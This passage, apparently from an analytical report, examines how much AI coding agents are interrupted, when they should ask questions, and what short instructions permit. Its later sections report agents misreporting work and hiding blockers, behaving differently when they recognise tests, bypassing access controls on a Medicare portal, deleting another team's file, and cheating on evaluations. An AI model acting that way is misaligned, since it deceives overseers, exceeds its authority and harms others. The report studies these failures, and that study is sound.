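| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
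| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step by hand | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude most often stopped to ask the user to choose a method. Leaving the method out of the instructions may therefore save the user less work than expected, because they still have to make part of that decision when Claude asks. This is still easier than writing the method, since choosing between two proposals takes less knowledge than coming up with them.

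At least 19% of interruptions had little to do with the agent failing. The person had what they needed, wanted to do the next step by hand or had changed their mind. So a company that counts every interruption as a sign that the agent failed will underestimate its agents. The counts don't show whether Claude asked questions at the right moments, and some questions may come from features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before it changes anything.

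### Testing the deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people could step in less often without getting worse results. The study's three kinds of evidence can each be explained in other ways.

The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, and Anthropic argues that capability alone therefore doesn't determine their length. But better models could have produced the same smooth rise, because people take time to switch to a new model and longer to learn what it can do, and the chart shows a seven-day average. The decline after mid-January is stronger evidence that something besides capability affects the longest turns, although it doesn't show that the agents could have continued successfully for longer.

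The results from Anthropic's staff don't show unused ability either. Agents succeeded more often and people stepped in less, as we would expect if the autonomy they exercised were keeping up with their ability. To show that agents have unused ability, Anthropic would need evidence that the remaining 3.3 interventions per session were unnecessary.

The gap between METR's five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 42-minute turns may be smaller than it looks, because an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would do five hours of human work in about 42 minutes. One turn in a thousand may therefore already be near the horizon. The other turns are shorter at least partly because most requests are small, such as changing a button's label. Also, few shop owners would leave an agent alone with a job that it fails half the time.

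A direct test would copy sessions at the moment someone steps in, let the agent continue without help in each copy, and count how often it reaches a result the person would accept. A company could also turn on automatic approval for a random selection of harmless tasks and compare the results with those from the other harmless tasks.

Some overhang seems likely for short programming tasks, because Claude Code's default settings make beginners approve even trivial actions. According to a later study by Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Combined with turns of under a minute, this suggests that many users stay at the keyboard and work alongside it. It is harder to say whether they need to, but OpenAI's data on longer tasks suggest that people often need to.

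### OpenAI's unaided completion rates

OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November report's figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

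| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate varied even more with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users (inference and serving). Monitoring is a narrow task, checking whether something has gone wrong, while inference code has to be fast and correct and fit into a large existing system. Monitoring jobs may also be shorter, which would explain part of the difference.

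In September, OpenAI explained that an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reviews the work, judged whether each task had succeeded, without using a prepared test. Difficulty was measured by the estimated time a human would need, but nobody was timed doing the tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, along with any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison uses an updated method, so its figures don't continue the September series.

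Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can distort the reported rate considerably. If a fifth of all tasks had unclear results, a reported rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. The omitted tasks are also probably not typical, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a research plan was sensible. The reported rates therefore probably describe easily checked work better than open-ended work.

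Some of the tasks that agents did not complete unaided still succeeded with help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but that 75% includes tasks that succeeded after someone helped. OpenAI's September report found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, more than 70% of tasks succeeded in the end, since agents completed 35% unaided.

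This may be why researchers value agents that finish fewer than half of these tasks alone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. In interviews, researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop".

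In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays), far longer than anyone could watch them. More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. One agent can then wait for an answer while its user deals with another, so counting interventions no longer measures how much attention each agent received.

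Anthropic measures its own research differently. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task can count even if someone stepped in several times. The measure also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's ratings. Comparing this 26% with OpenAI's 46% therefore doesn't show whose agents need less help.

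### When the mix of tasks changes

Success rates can be misleading because people give agents different work as the agents improve. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones without help, and its successor completes 95% and 40%. The company trusts the new agent with harder work, so the 100 monthly tasks change from 80 easy and 20 hard to 30 easy and 70 hard. The overall success rate falls from 76% to 56.5%, even though the new agent is better at both kinds of task.

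| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks completed | 72 of 80 | 28.5 of 30 |
| Hard tasks completed | 4 of 20 | 28 of 70 |
| Overall rate | 76% | 56.5% |

The overall rate falls by almost 20 percentage points, although the agent improved at every kind of task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A change in the mix of tasks can also make an agent seem to improve when it hasn't. The old agent would go from completing 41% of its tasks to 76% if it switched from the harder mix to the easier one.

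Comparing both agents on the same mix of tasks fixes this. With the company's original tasks, the new agent's rate would be 84%, against 76% for the old one. With the harder mix, it would be 56.5% against 41%. The size of the improvement depends on the mix, but in this case the new agent does better on both.

OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person, which partly controls for changes in the mix of tasks. A shift from three-hour tasks to six-hour ones can't distort the rate within each time band, but a shift from one kind of work to another can. Suppose half of the tasks in a band were monitoring jobs and half were inference code, with OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25%. The combined rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to 65.5% even if the agents stayed the same.

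The September report found notable growth at OpenAI between January and August in the use of agents to monitor runs, which they do well, and this would push the rates up. It also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would pull the rates down. OpenAI warns that its November figures don't isolate changes in capability, and that researchers may have changed what they assigned. The rise from 23% to 46% is so large that better agents probably explain some of it, but the two percentages don't show how much.

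People outside OpenAI are also asking AI agents to do longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied how Codex was used by people with personal accounts, people in organisations and OpenAI's own staff. To protect users' privacy, an automated system analysed the requests. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. Over the same period, the share of individual users who made at least one request for a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

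That figure counts requests regardless of their outcome, so it reflects what people attempt more than what succeeds. It also rises when people use the tool more, because each extra request is another chance to pass eight hours. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

About 27% used skills, which are stored, shareable instructions for complicated workflows. Skills make it harder to claim that agents need less instruction. A shop owner might write two pages about handling returns, save them as a skill and afterwards type only "deal with today's returns". The request would be short and the owner would rarely step in, but the agent would still be following two pages of instructions.

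### Do company data refute the forecasts?

In November, Naam used these OpenAI figures and data from Google on its Gemini 4 Argon model to argue that influential forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. The forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizons, and some expect that as early as 2027 agents will do work that takes people years. Naam compared a benchmark-based estimate for the leading models on September 1 with the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside the two companies. The benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

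The gap depends on the comparison. When Naam matches the benchmark estimates to the models in the companies' data, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The ratios are 111 and 114 against the original version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Even the smallest ratio is far larger than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for a systematic error in METR's timing of people.

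OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If its two bands stand for tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives these horizons for unaided work:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Each column is based on only two data points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and the table may explain why he finds slow progress where METR finds fast progress. The 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks.

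This difference could arise because some of the tasks people delegate are impossible, as someone noted in reply to Naam. The data may not exist, the agent may lack access to the right system, or the idea could never work. METR's collection should contain far fewer of these, since people have completed most of the tasks in it. Suppose a fixed share of an agent's tasks is impossible, and that on the rest it has an 8-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.7 per doubling, the steepness used in the earlier example.

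| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 31 minutes |
| 19% | 5 hours | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | None |

When a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 80% of the time, so it has no 80% horizon. When the share is just below a fifth, the 80% horizon is tiny however capable the agent is. The 50% horizon changes much less. An internal horizon of 12 minutes is therefore weak evidence about what agents can do, unless we know how many of the tasks were possible.

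But Naam is still partly right, because real companies do assign impossible tasks, and somebody has to discover that they are impossible. A forecast of how much work a company can leave to agents should include these tasks.

METR and OpenAI may also be measuring human hours differently. METR times newcomers to the code, who in one small comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the system, it will give a much shorter time for the same job. METR's latest horizon of roughly a working week is about 18 times the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, so this difference in familiarity might explain much or even nearly all of the gap.

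The internal horizon may also be growing slowly because researchers have changed what they delegate. If they trust their agents more, they may give them harder problems of the same estimated length, as in the example where a better agent's overall rate fell. The horizon would then grow more slowly than the agents' ability. But researchers may instead have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, in which case true progress is even slower than Naam thinks. A company could settle this by giving its old and new agents the same sample of past requests.

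Given these replies, the data are weak evidence against METR's measurements, which cover well-specified tasks that people have mostly completed. Naam's case against the forecasts is stronger, because anyone who predicts that companies will soon leave months of work to agents has to assume that benchmark results carry over to the requests people actually make. At OpenAI, they have so far carried over only in part. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, notes that people often misread METR's original chart because its measures are complex.

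OpenAI and Google may also be unrepresentative, since another company's models could need less help. Naam considers the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead, and criticises the company for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot repeat for Claude the calculation that OpenAI's figures allow until Anthropic publishes unaided completion rates by task length.

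## Missing information and when to ask

Many of the interventions companies count are answers to an agent's questions. An agent that reaches a point its instructions don't cover can look for the missing information, guess, or ask. Searching takes time, a wrong guess may mean redoing the work, and a question interrupts someone who may have delegated the task to avoid interruptions. The best choice depends partly on whether the answer exists and who has it.

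### Facts, preferences and decisions

The shop owner's request to reduce abandoned checkouts leaves out information of three kinds.

| What is missing | Example | Where the answer is | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The step at which most customers leave | The shop's logs | Look it up |
| A preference | Whether the owner would accept discounts for hesitant customers | The owner's head | Ask |
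| A decision | Whether to stop selling to countries where delivery costs more than most orders | Nowhere yet | Work out the options and let the owner choose |

Asking the owner where customers leave would waste the owner's time, and the answer might be less accurate than the logs. The logs can't show whether the owner minds discounts, although they may contain hints. If the shop has never held a sale, the owner probably dislikes sales or has never thought of holding one. The owner could answer a question about delivery at once but might regret the answer, having never seen what the foreign orders cost. The agent would do better to collect those figures before asking.

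Some gaps look like missing facts but are missing preferences. Suppose the payment company and the shop's database give different sales figures because only one subtracts refunds. The agent can look up both figures, but not which one the owner means by "sales". A preference can also become a fact that the agent can look up. If the owner adds "no discounts" to the agent's standing instructions after the agent first asks about discounts, it doesn't need to ask again in later sessions.

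### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *C* > *q*

- *p* is the chance that the agent's best reading of the instruction is wrong.
- *C* is the cost of acting on a wrong reading.
- *q* is the cost of the question, including any delay.

Suppose a wrong reading would lead to five hours of rework, and waiting for the owner's answer would take 15 minutes.

| Chance of a wrong reading | Expected rework | Cost of asking | Better choice |
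|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | Ask |
| 5% | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Either |
| 3% | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | Go ahead |

An agent has more reason to ask before an irreversible action, because a few hours of rework can't undo a mistake. Suppose there is again a 3% chance of a wrong reading, but the next step is to email a discount code to 10,000 past customers. If 500 of them use it to save $8 each, an unwanted email costs the owner $4,000. The expected loss is $120, which is probably more than a 15-minute delay would cost. To justify deleting the only copy of the order history without asking, *p* would have to be almost zero, and an agent can rarely be that sure. It can sometimes reduce *C* instead, by making a backup first or sending the code to only ten customers.

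The rule also assumes the person can answer. If the reply has only a one-in-five chance of correcting a wrong reading, the question in the first row saves 12 minutes on average and isn't worth spending 15 on. An owner who doesn't program may be unable to say how the database should store postcodes, but could easily say whether the shop will ever sell to Canada, where postcodes contain letters. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies both the value of missing information and whether users can supply it. It uses 700 underspecified software tasks, in which an agent questions a simulated user before starting work. To estimate which categories of information matter most, it uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit for a result among the factors that contributed to it.

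The assumption that the agent knows *p* is harder to meet. If it believes that the chance of a wrong reading is 3% when it is really 20%, it goes ahead and loses 60 minutes on average, 45 more than the question would have taken. If it believes the chance is 20% when it is really 3%, it asks unnecessarily and wastes only 6 minutes on average. So in this example overconfidence wastes more than seven times as much time as underconfidence, and an agent that doubts its own estimate should lean towards asking.

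An agent also has to notice another reading of its instructions before it can estimate how likely that reading is. This is easier when something fails. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a tool call fails because a detail is missing, and the agent asks a specific question and tries again with the answer. The paper's training method rewards questions that recover missing information, so that agents don't learn merely to sound conversational. But sending an unwanted discount email produces no error message, so an agent that asked only after failures would send it.

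### Taking information out of tasks

Researchers can test how agents handle incomplete instructions by removing information from complete ones. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) was an early study of this kind in software engineering, and *Asking What Matters* cites it among studies that identify ambiguity and missing information as leading causes of agents' failures.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest tests, adapts 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and transcribing audio, into seven versions each. One version is complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the limits are either ambiguous or missing. In a task about counting the lines in a file, for example, the ambiguous instruction is to produce a suitable summary, and another version names the file without specifying what to produce.

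They tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses and ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total. Each run could last up to five minutes. Agents could ask questions, but nobody replied. They judged every version against the original complete instruction, and a run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept within the limits.

| Instruction | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers | Share of lost success recovered |
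|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

A low success rate doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. An agent given only a file's name can't tell that the sender wanted its lines counted, so it should ask, but the benchmark counts an unanswered question as an unfinished task. How often agents asked is therefore more informative than how often they succeeded. In three of the harnesses, they asked in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions, and in the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. The average across the four is about one run in seven.

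To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run that contained a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average on the complete instruction. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the lost success this recovers. Even when the goal was missing, answers would have recovered only 38% of the loss. The remaining 62% came from runs in which the agent never asked.

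Agents rarely asked about limits. When the instructions left the limits out, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke an unstated limit in every task they finished. Whether they should have followed those limits without being told is a question about permission.

When context was missing, agents used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with complete instructions and still did much worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used some of these extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. The shop's two sales figures would cause the same problem, since more searching turns up candidates without showing which one the person meant.

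How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, though NullClaw accounts for most of that difference. A company can therefore probably make its agents ask more by changing the harness and keeping the same model. NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 percentage points below that of Codex, but would have been an estimated 6.4 points higher if its agents' questions had been answered. The company should test the harness and model together, because moving from another harness, OpenClaw, to NullClaw raised the success rate of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1.

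The results also varied from run to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most successful model on incomplete instructions, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of them, and all three times on 11.0%. One success with an incomplete instruction is therefore weak evidence that the same instruction will work next time.

### When the details arrive later

The estimate in *AM-Bench* assumes that an agent that gets an answer partway through does as well as one that knew everything from the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. In simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of writing and coding task, performance fell by 39% on average when users supplied the details over several messages instead of in one. The models lost some ability, but they mainly became less reliable, and they didn't recover after making a mistake.

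Those models are now old, and they were holding conversations rather than working through long tasks with tools. But Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in *Found in Conversation* (May 2026) that even frontier models still had the problem.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user intends, and they report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding reduces the loss significantly. Chen and colleagues trained the version of a model that received the information in pieces to imitate the version that saw it all in one message. Small models from four families recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

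No stronger model taught these models, so they must already have had the ability. This fits the argument about intent, but it also fits the possibility that the models simply handled long conversations erratically. The training worked on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it may not work as well on leading models, which are thought to have far more.

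These results favour asking early. A question asked three hours into a five-hour job can save at most the last two hours, and the agent then has to abandon an interpretation it has already built on. If it struggles to do that, the owner may get a better result by starting a new session with a single instruction that combines the original request and the answer.

### Too few questions and too many

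Agents in *AM-Bench* mostly asked too little. But if a test only rewarded questions, an agent could do well by asking about everything. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking a user who can see the complete instruction. To measure the benefit of questions as well as their number, it records how often agents ask, how many questions they ask, and how much performance improves per question. It also varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be.

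A made-up example shows why the gain per question matters. Two agents each succeed on 40% of incomplete tasks without help. One asks a single question per task, which raises its success rate to 60%, while the other asks four and reaches 64%. The first gains 20 percentage points per question and the second 6. If a failure costs five hours and each question costs 15 minutes, the savings per task are:

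| | Rework avoided | Cost of questions | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Four questions | 72 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |

The agent that succeeds less often is the better assistant here. If a failure wasted 50 hours, the extra questions would be worth asking, because the agent that asks them would save a net 11 hours, compared with 9 hours 45 minutes for the other agent. So there is no ideal number of questions in general, and a benchmark that reports only success rates can favour the less useful agent.

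Asking too much is also a practical problem. GPT-6 Astra may stop when the user would prefer that it make an assumption, and Claude Code's users may not care about some of the choices it offers. One remedy is to make questions less disruptive. OpenAI says that in Codex the model can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes a sensible assumption where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. If such a question takes only two minutes of the owner's attention and causes no delay, even the 3% chance of five hours' rework justifies it.

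Both *AM-Bench* and *LHAW* remove information from a complete instruction, so every question about the missing part has an answer. Real owners often haven't decided yet. Doing well on these benchmarks shows that an agent can recover a preference, but not that it can help someone decide, for example, whether to keep selling abroad.

### Reporting what went wrong

An agent that guesses can still limit the damage by reporting the guess. If it reports that it counted sales after refunds, the owner can correct this in a minute, before ordering stock based on the wrong figure. For reversible work, a clearly reported assumption can replace a question. This wouldn't work for the discount email, because the owner would read the report after the customers had read the offer.

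Reports matter more when instructions are short, because the owner has less to check them against. If the agent couldn't open the customers' complaints and based its advice on page speeds alone, an owner who didn't know the complaints were needed might think the advice was complete.

Some agents have noticed that information was missing and neither asked for it nor reported the gap honestly. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (2026) quotes two such incidents from OpenAI's account of testing that model. In one, the model couldn't find the remote computers named in its task and substituted three others, which the article classes as destructive overreach. Asking first would have prevented this mistake. In the other, the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. The false statement gave readers of the draft less reason to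 check the equation.

OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, have a milder form of this fault. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests both models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, discusses this under "Blocker Deception". The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models left out obstacles they knew about, so detecting missing information better would not have been enough.

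OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging, since instructions are much cheaper than retraining a model. But these instructions are part of the harness, so a company that uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its own product would have to write and test its own. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so its reports in ordinary work may differ from those in the tests.

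The harness records every tool call, including those that fail, so a company could use a separate program to compare that record with the agent's report and list any failure the agent left out. The program would catch a missing file, but probably not a guess the agent didn't mention about what "sales" means.

### Should a better model need to ask?

One objection is that asking is a sign of weakness, and that a better model should infer what the person wants. Good human assistants ask less as they get to know their employer. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at filling routine gaps from context, which lowers *p*.

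Faster agents also lower *C*. If an agent can redo five hours of human work in 40 minutes, a 20% chance of a wrong reading adds 8 minutes on average, so going ahead is better than a 15-minute delay. This holds only if the work is reversible and the owner notices the mistake quickly, but much routine work meets both conditions.

It is less clear that models get better at inferring what people want as they get better at solving problems. *AM-Bench* tests this fairly directly because nobody answered the agents' questions, so they could succeed only by finding or guessing what was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth of the five models with incomplete ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with complete instructions and first when the goal was missing. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they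 show that a model can rank high on one ability and low on the other.

Mowshowitz came to a similar view of GPT-6.2 Astra after its release. He thinks it solves extremely hard problems but struggles with the question "what did the user want me to do", and he says most users' reactions were negative. This is one commentator's judgement, based partly on what users chose to report, so it is weaker evidence than the benchmark.

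Inference also has a limit that no improvement in models can remove. If two shops have identical logs and instructions but their owners disagree about discounts, an agent that sees only the logs and instructions has no basis for treating the shops differently, however intelligent it is. If it offers discounts in both, it will be wrong in one. A better model can still estimate more accurately how many such owners would object, which gives it a better value of *p* for deciding whether to ask.

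If the owner hasn't decided, there is no preference to infer, and an agent that goes ahead makes the decision itself. The owner may be glad to let the agent choose the colour of a button, but probably not which countries the shop sells to.

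## What an instruction permits

An agent that goes ahead without asking may do something that the person who gave it the task would have refused. Its authority consists of the actions that person has permitted or would accept. A short instruction specifies few of these actions, so the agent has to work out most of the limits on its authority as well as how to do the task.

### Able, asked and allowed

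The instruction "Reduce abandoned checkouts" specifies an outcome. The actions the agent can take depend on the model and on the tools and passwords in its harness, but the actions it is allowed to take depend mainly on the owner. Five ways to reduce abandoned checkouts show how much these two sets of actions can differ.

| Way to reduce abandoned checkouts | Can the agent do it? | Would the figure fall? | May the agent do it? |
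|---|---|---|---|
| Show the delivery charge earlier | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Offer hesitant customers a discount | Yes, if the harness contains a key to the discount system | Probably | Depends on the owner |
| Turn off a fraud check that delays payment | Yes | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Hide the checkout button from hesitant customers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy a competitor's private sales records to learn what works | Perhaps | Perhaps | No, and the owner can't permit it |

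The instruction mentions none of the five. The owner could add a rule about each, but nobody can list every possible means in advance.

People also judge an action differently once they know how it turned out. An owner may forgive an unapproved discount that brings in a record month but object to one that loses money, even if it seemed reasonable at the time. A fairer test is whether the owner would have agreed beforehand, given a description of the action and its likely effects. An agent can fail this test without having had any way to know that it was exceeding its authority. In *AM-Bench*, when the instructions left out the limits, agents broke an unstated limit in every task they finished. They all exceeded their authority, but breaking a limit reflects on an agent's judgement only if the agent could have worked out that limit from the task.

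Another reason the competitor's records are off limits is that they aren't the owner's to share. An OpenAI agent crossed a similar boundary in June 2026. While working on a health research task, it entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the agent bypassed access controls. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Whoever set the research task could not have authorised this access,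 however they worded the instruction.

### The argument from unmentioned means

The general worry about short instructions rests on three premises.

1. The less an instruction specifies, the more means it leaves to the agent.
2. Agents trained to reach outcomes may treat means that the instruction doesn't mention as available.
3. The person would refuse some of those means.

If all three are true, an agent can complete a task in a way that the person would have refused. A success rate measures only whether the agent completed the task, not whether its conduct was acceptable.

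The first premise is true only if the agent's access stays the same. An agent that can edit only the wording of the checkout page has few options, however short its instruction. An agent with the owner's administrator password could do almost anything, even if its task is a one-line repair.

### Does training on outcomes lead to cheating?

Reinforcement learning could produce the behaviour in the second premise. Suppose that a permitted method solves a training problem 60% of the time and a forbidden one solves it 90% of the time. If the scoring program checks only the outcome, training strengthens the forbidden method more. Now suppose the program also detects the forbidden method some of the time and scores those attempts as zero. The forbidden method stops being the more rewarding one when

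*d* > 1 − *a* / *f*

- *d* is the chance that the program detects the forbidden method.
- *a* is the success rate of the permitted method.
- *f* is the success rate of the forbidden method.

Here the program has to catch just over a third of the forbidden attempts. On a harder problem, where the permitted method works only 10% of the time, it has to catch about 89%. Training with a check that is good enough for easy problems may therefore teach a model to cheat on hard ones. Real training is more complicated, since developers also train models directly on how to behave.

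Some evidence supports this explanation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute also reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

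The wording of the instruction matters too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. But promising to accept whatever passes the tests comes close to permitting the cheat, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

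When agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of them cheated too. They may have taken the acceptance as a sign of what the person allowed. But that wouldn't explain why most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". Seeing the method seems to have been enough for many of them to copy it.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table gives eight of these rates, including some that InternetUA reports.

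| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent was told to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Because the agent did free up space, a check of free space alone would have recorded a success.

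Because the rates combine these kinds of cheating, they don't show how often each model exceeded its authority. They are also averages, so a model with a rate of 8% might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or every time in two of them and never in the rest. The difference would matter a great deal to a company whose work resembled those two. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate may also understate how often it would cheat outside tests, because OpenAI found more signs that this model recognises tests.

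The spread is still too large to dismiss. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% on the same scenarios, so a model's tendency to cheat must depend heavily on how its developer trains it. The second premise is true of many current agents, but training models to reach outcomes doesn't inevitably make it true.

### Would people really object?

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret". Users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped what they had meant to authorise, even if its output counted as successful. This directly supports the third premise and the conclusion.

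Most of the unwanted actions that people report, however, do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted by type and severity. Overeagerness was the most common type, at 43%. About 79% of the incidents caused no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% caused severe harm. Nobody verified the reports, and people may not bother to report trivial cases, so the true share of severe harm could be lower.

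How often agents exceed their authority depends on the tasks. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University found that agents did so in 19.2% of thousands of test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The article describes the agents as deciding that they knew better than their users. Some may instead have misread the instruction or lost track of part of it, and those faults need different fixes.

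### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues compiled the most detailed account of what users object to. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find those that described an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't wanted. They excluded failures of ability, such as being unable to fix a bug. The remaining 4,367 posts contained 6,623 separate failures, which they sorted into 23 types and seven groups in a scheme they call MANDATE.

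| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
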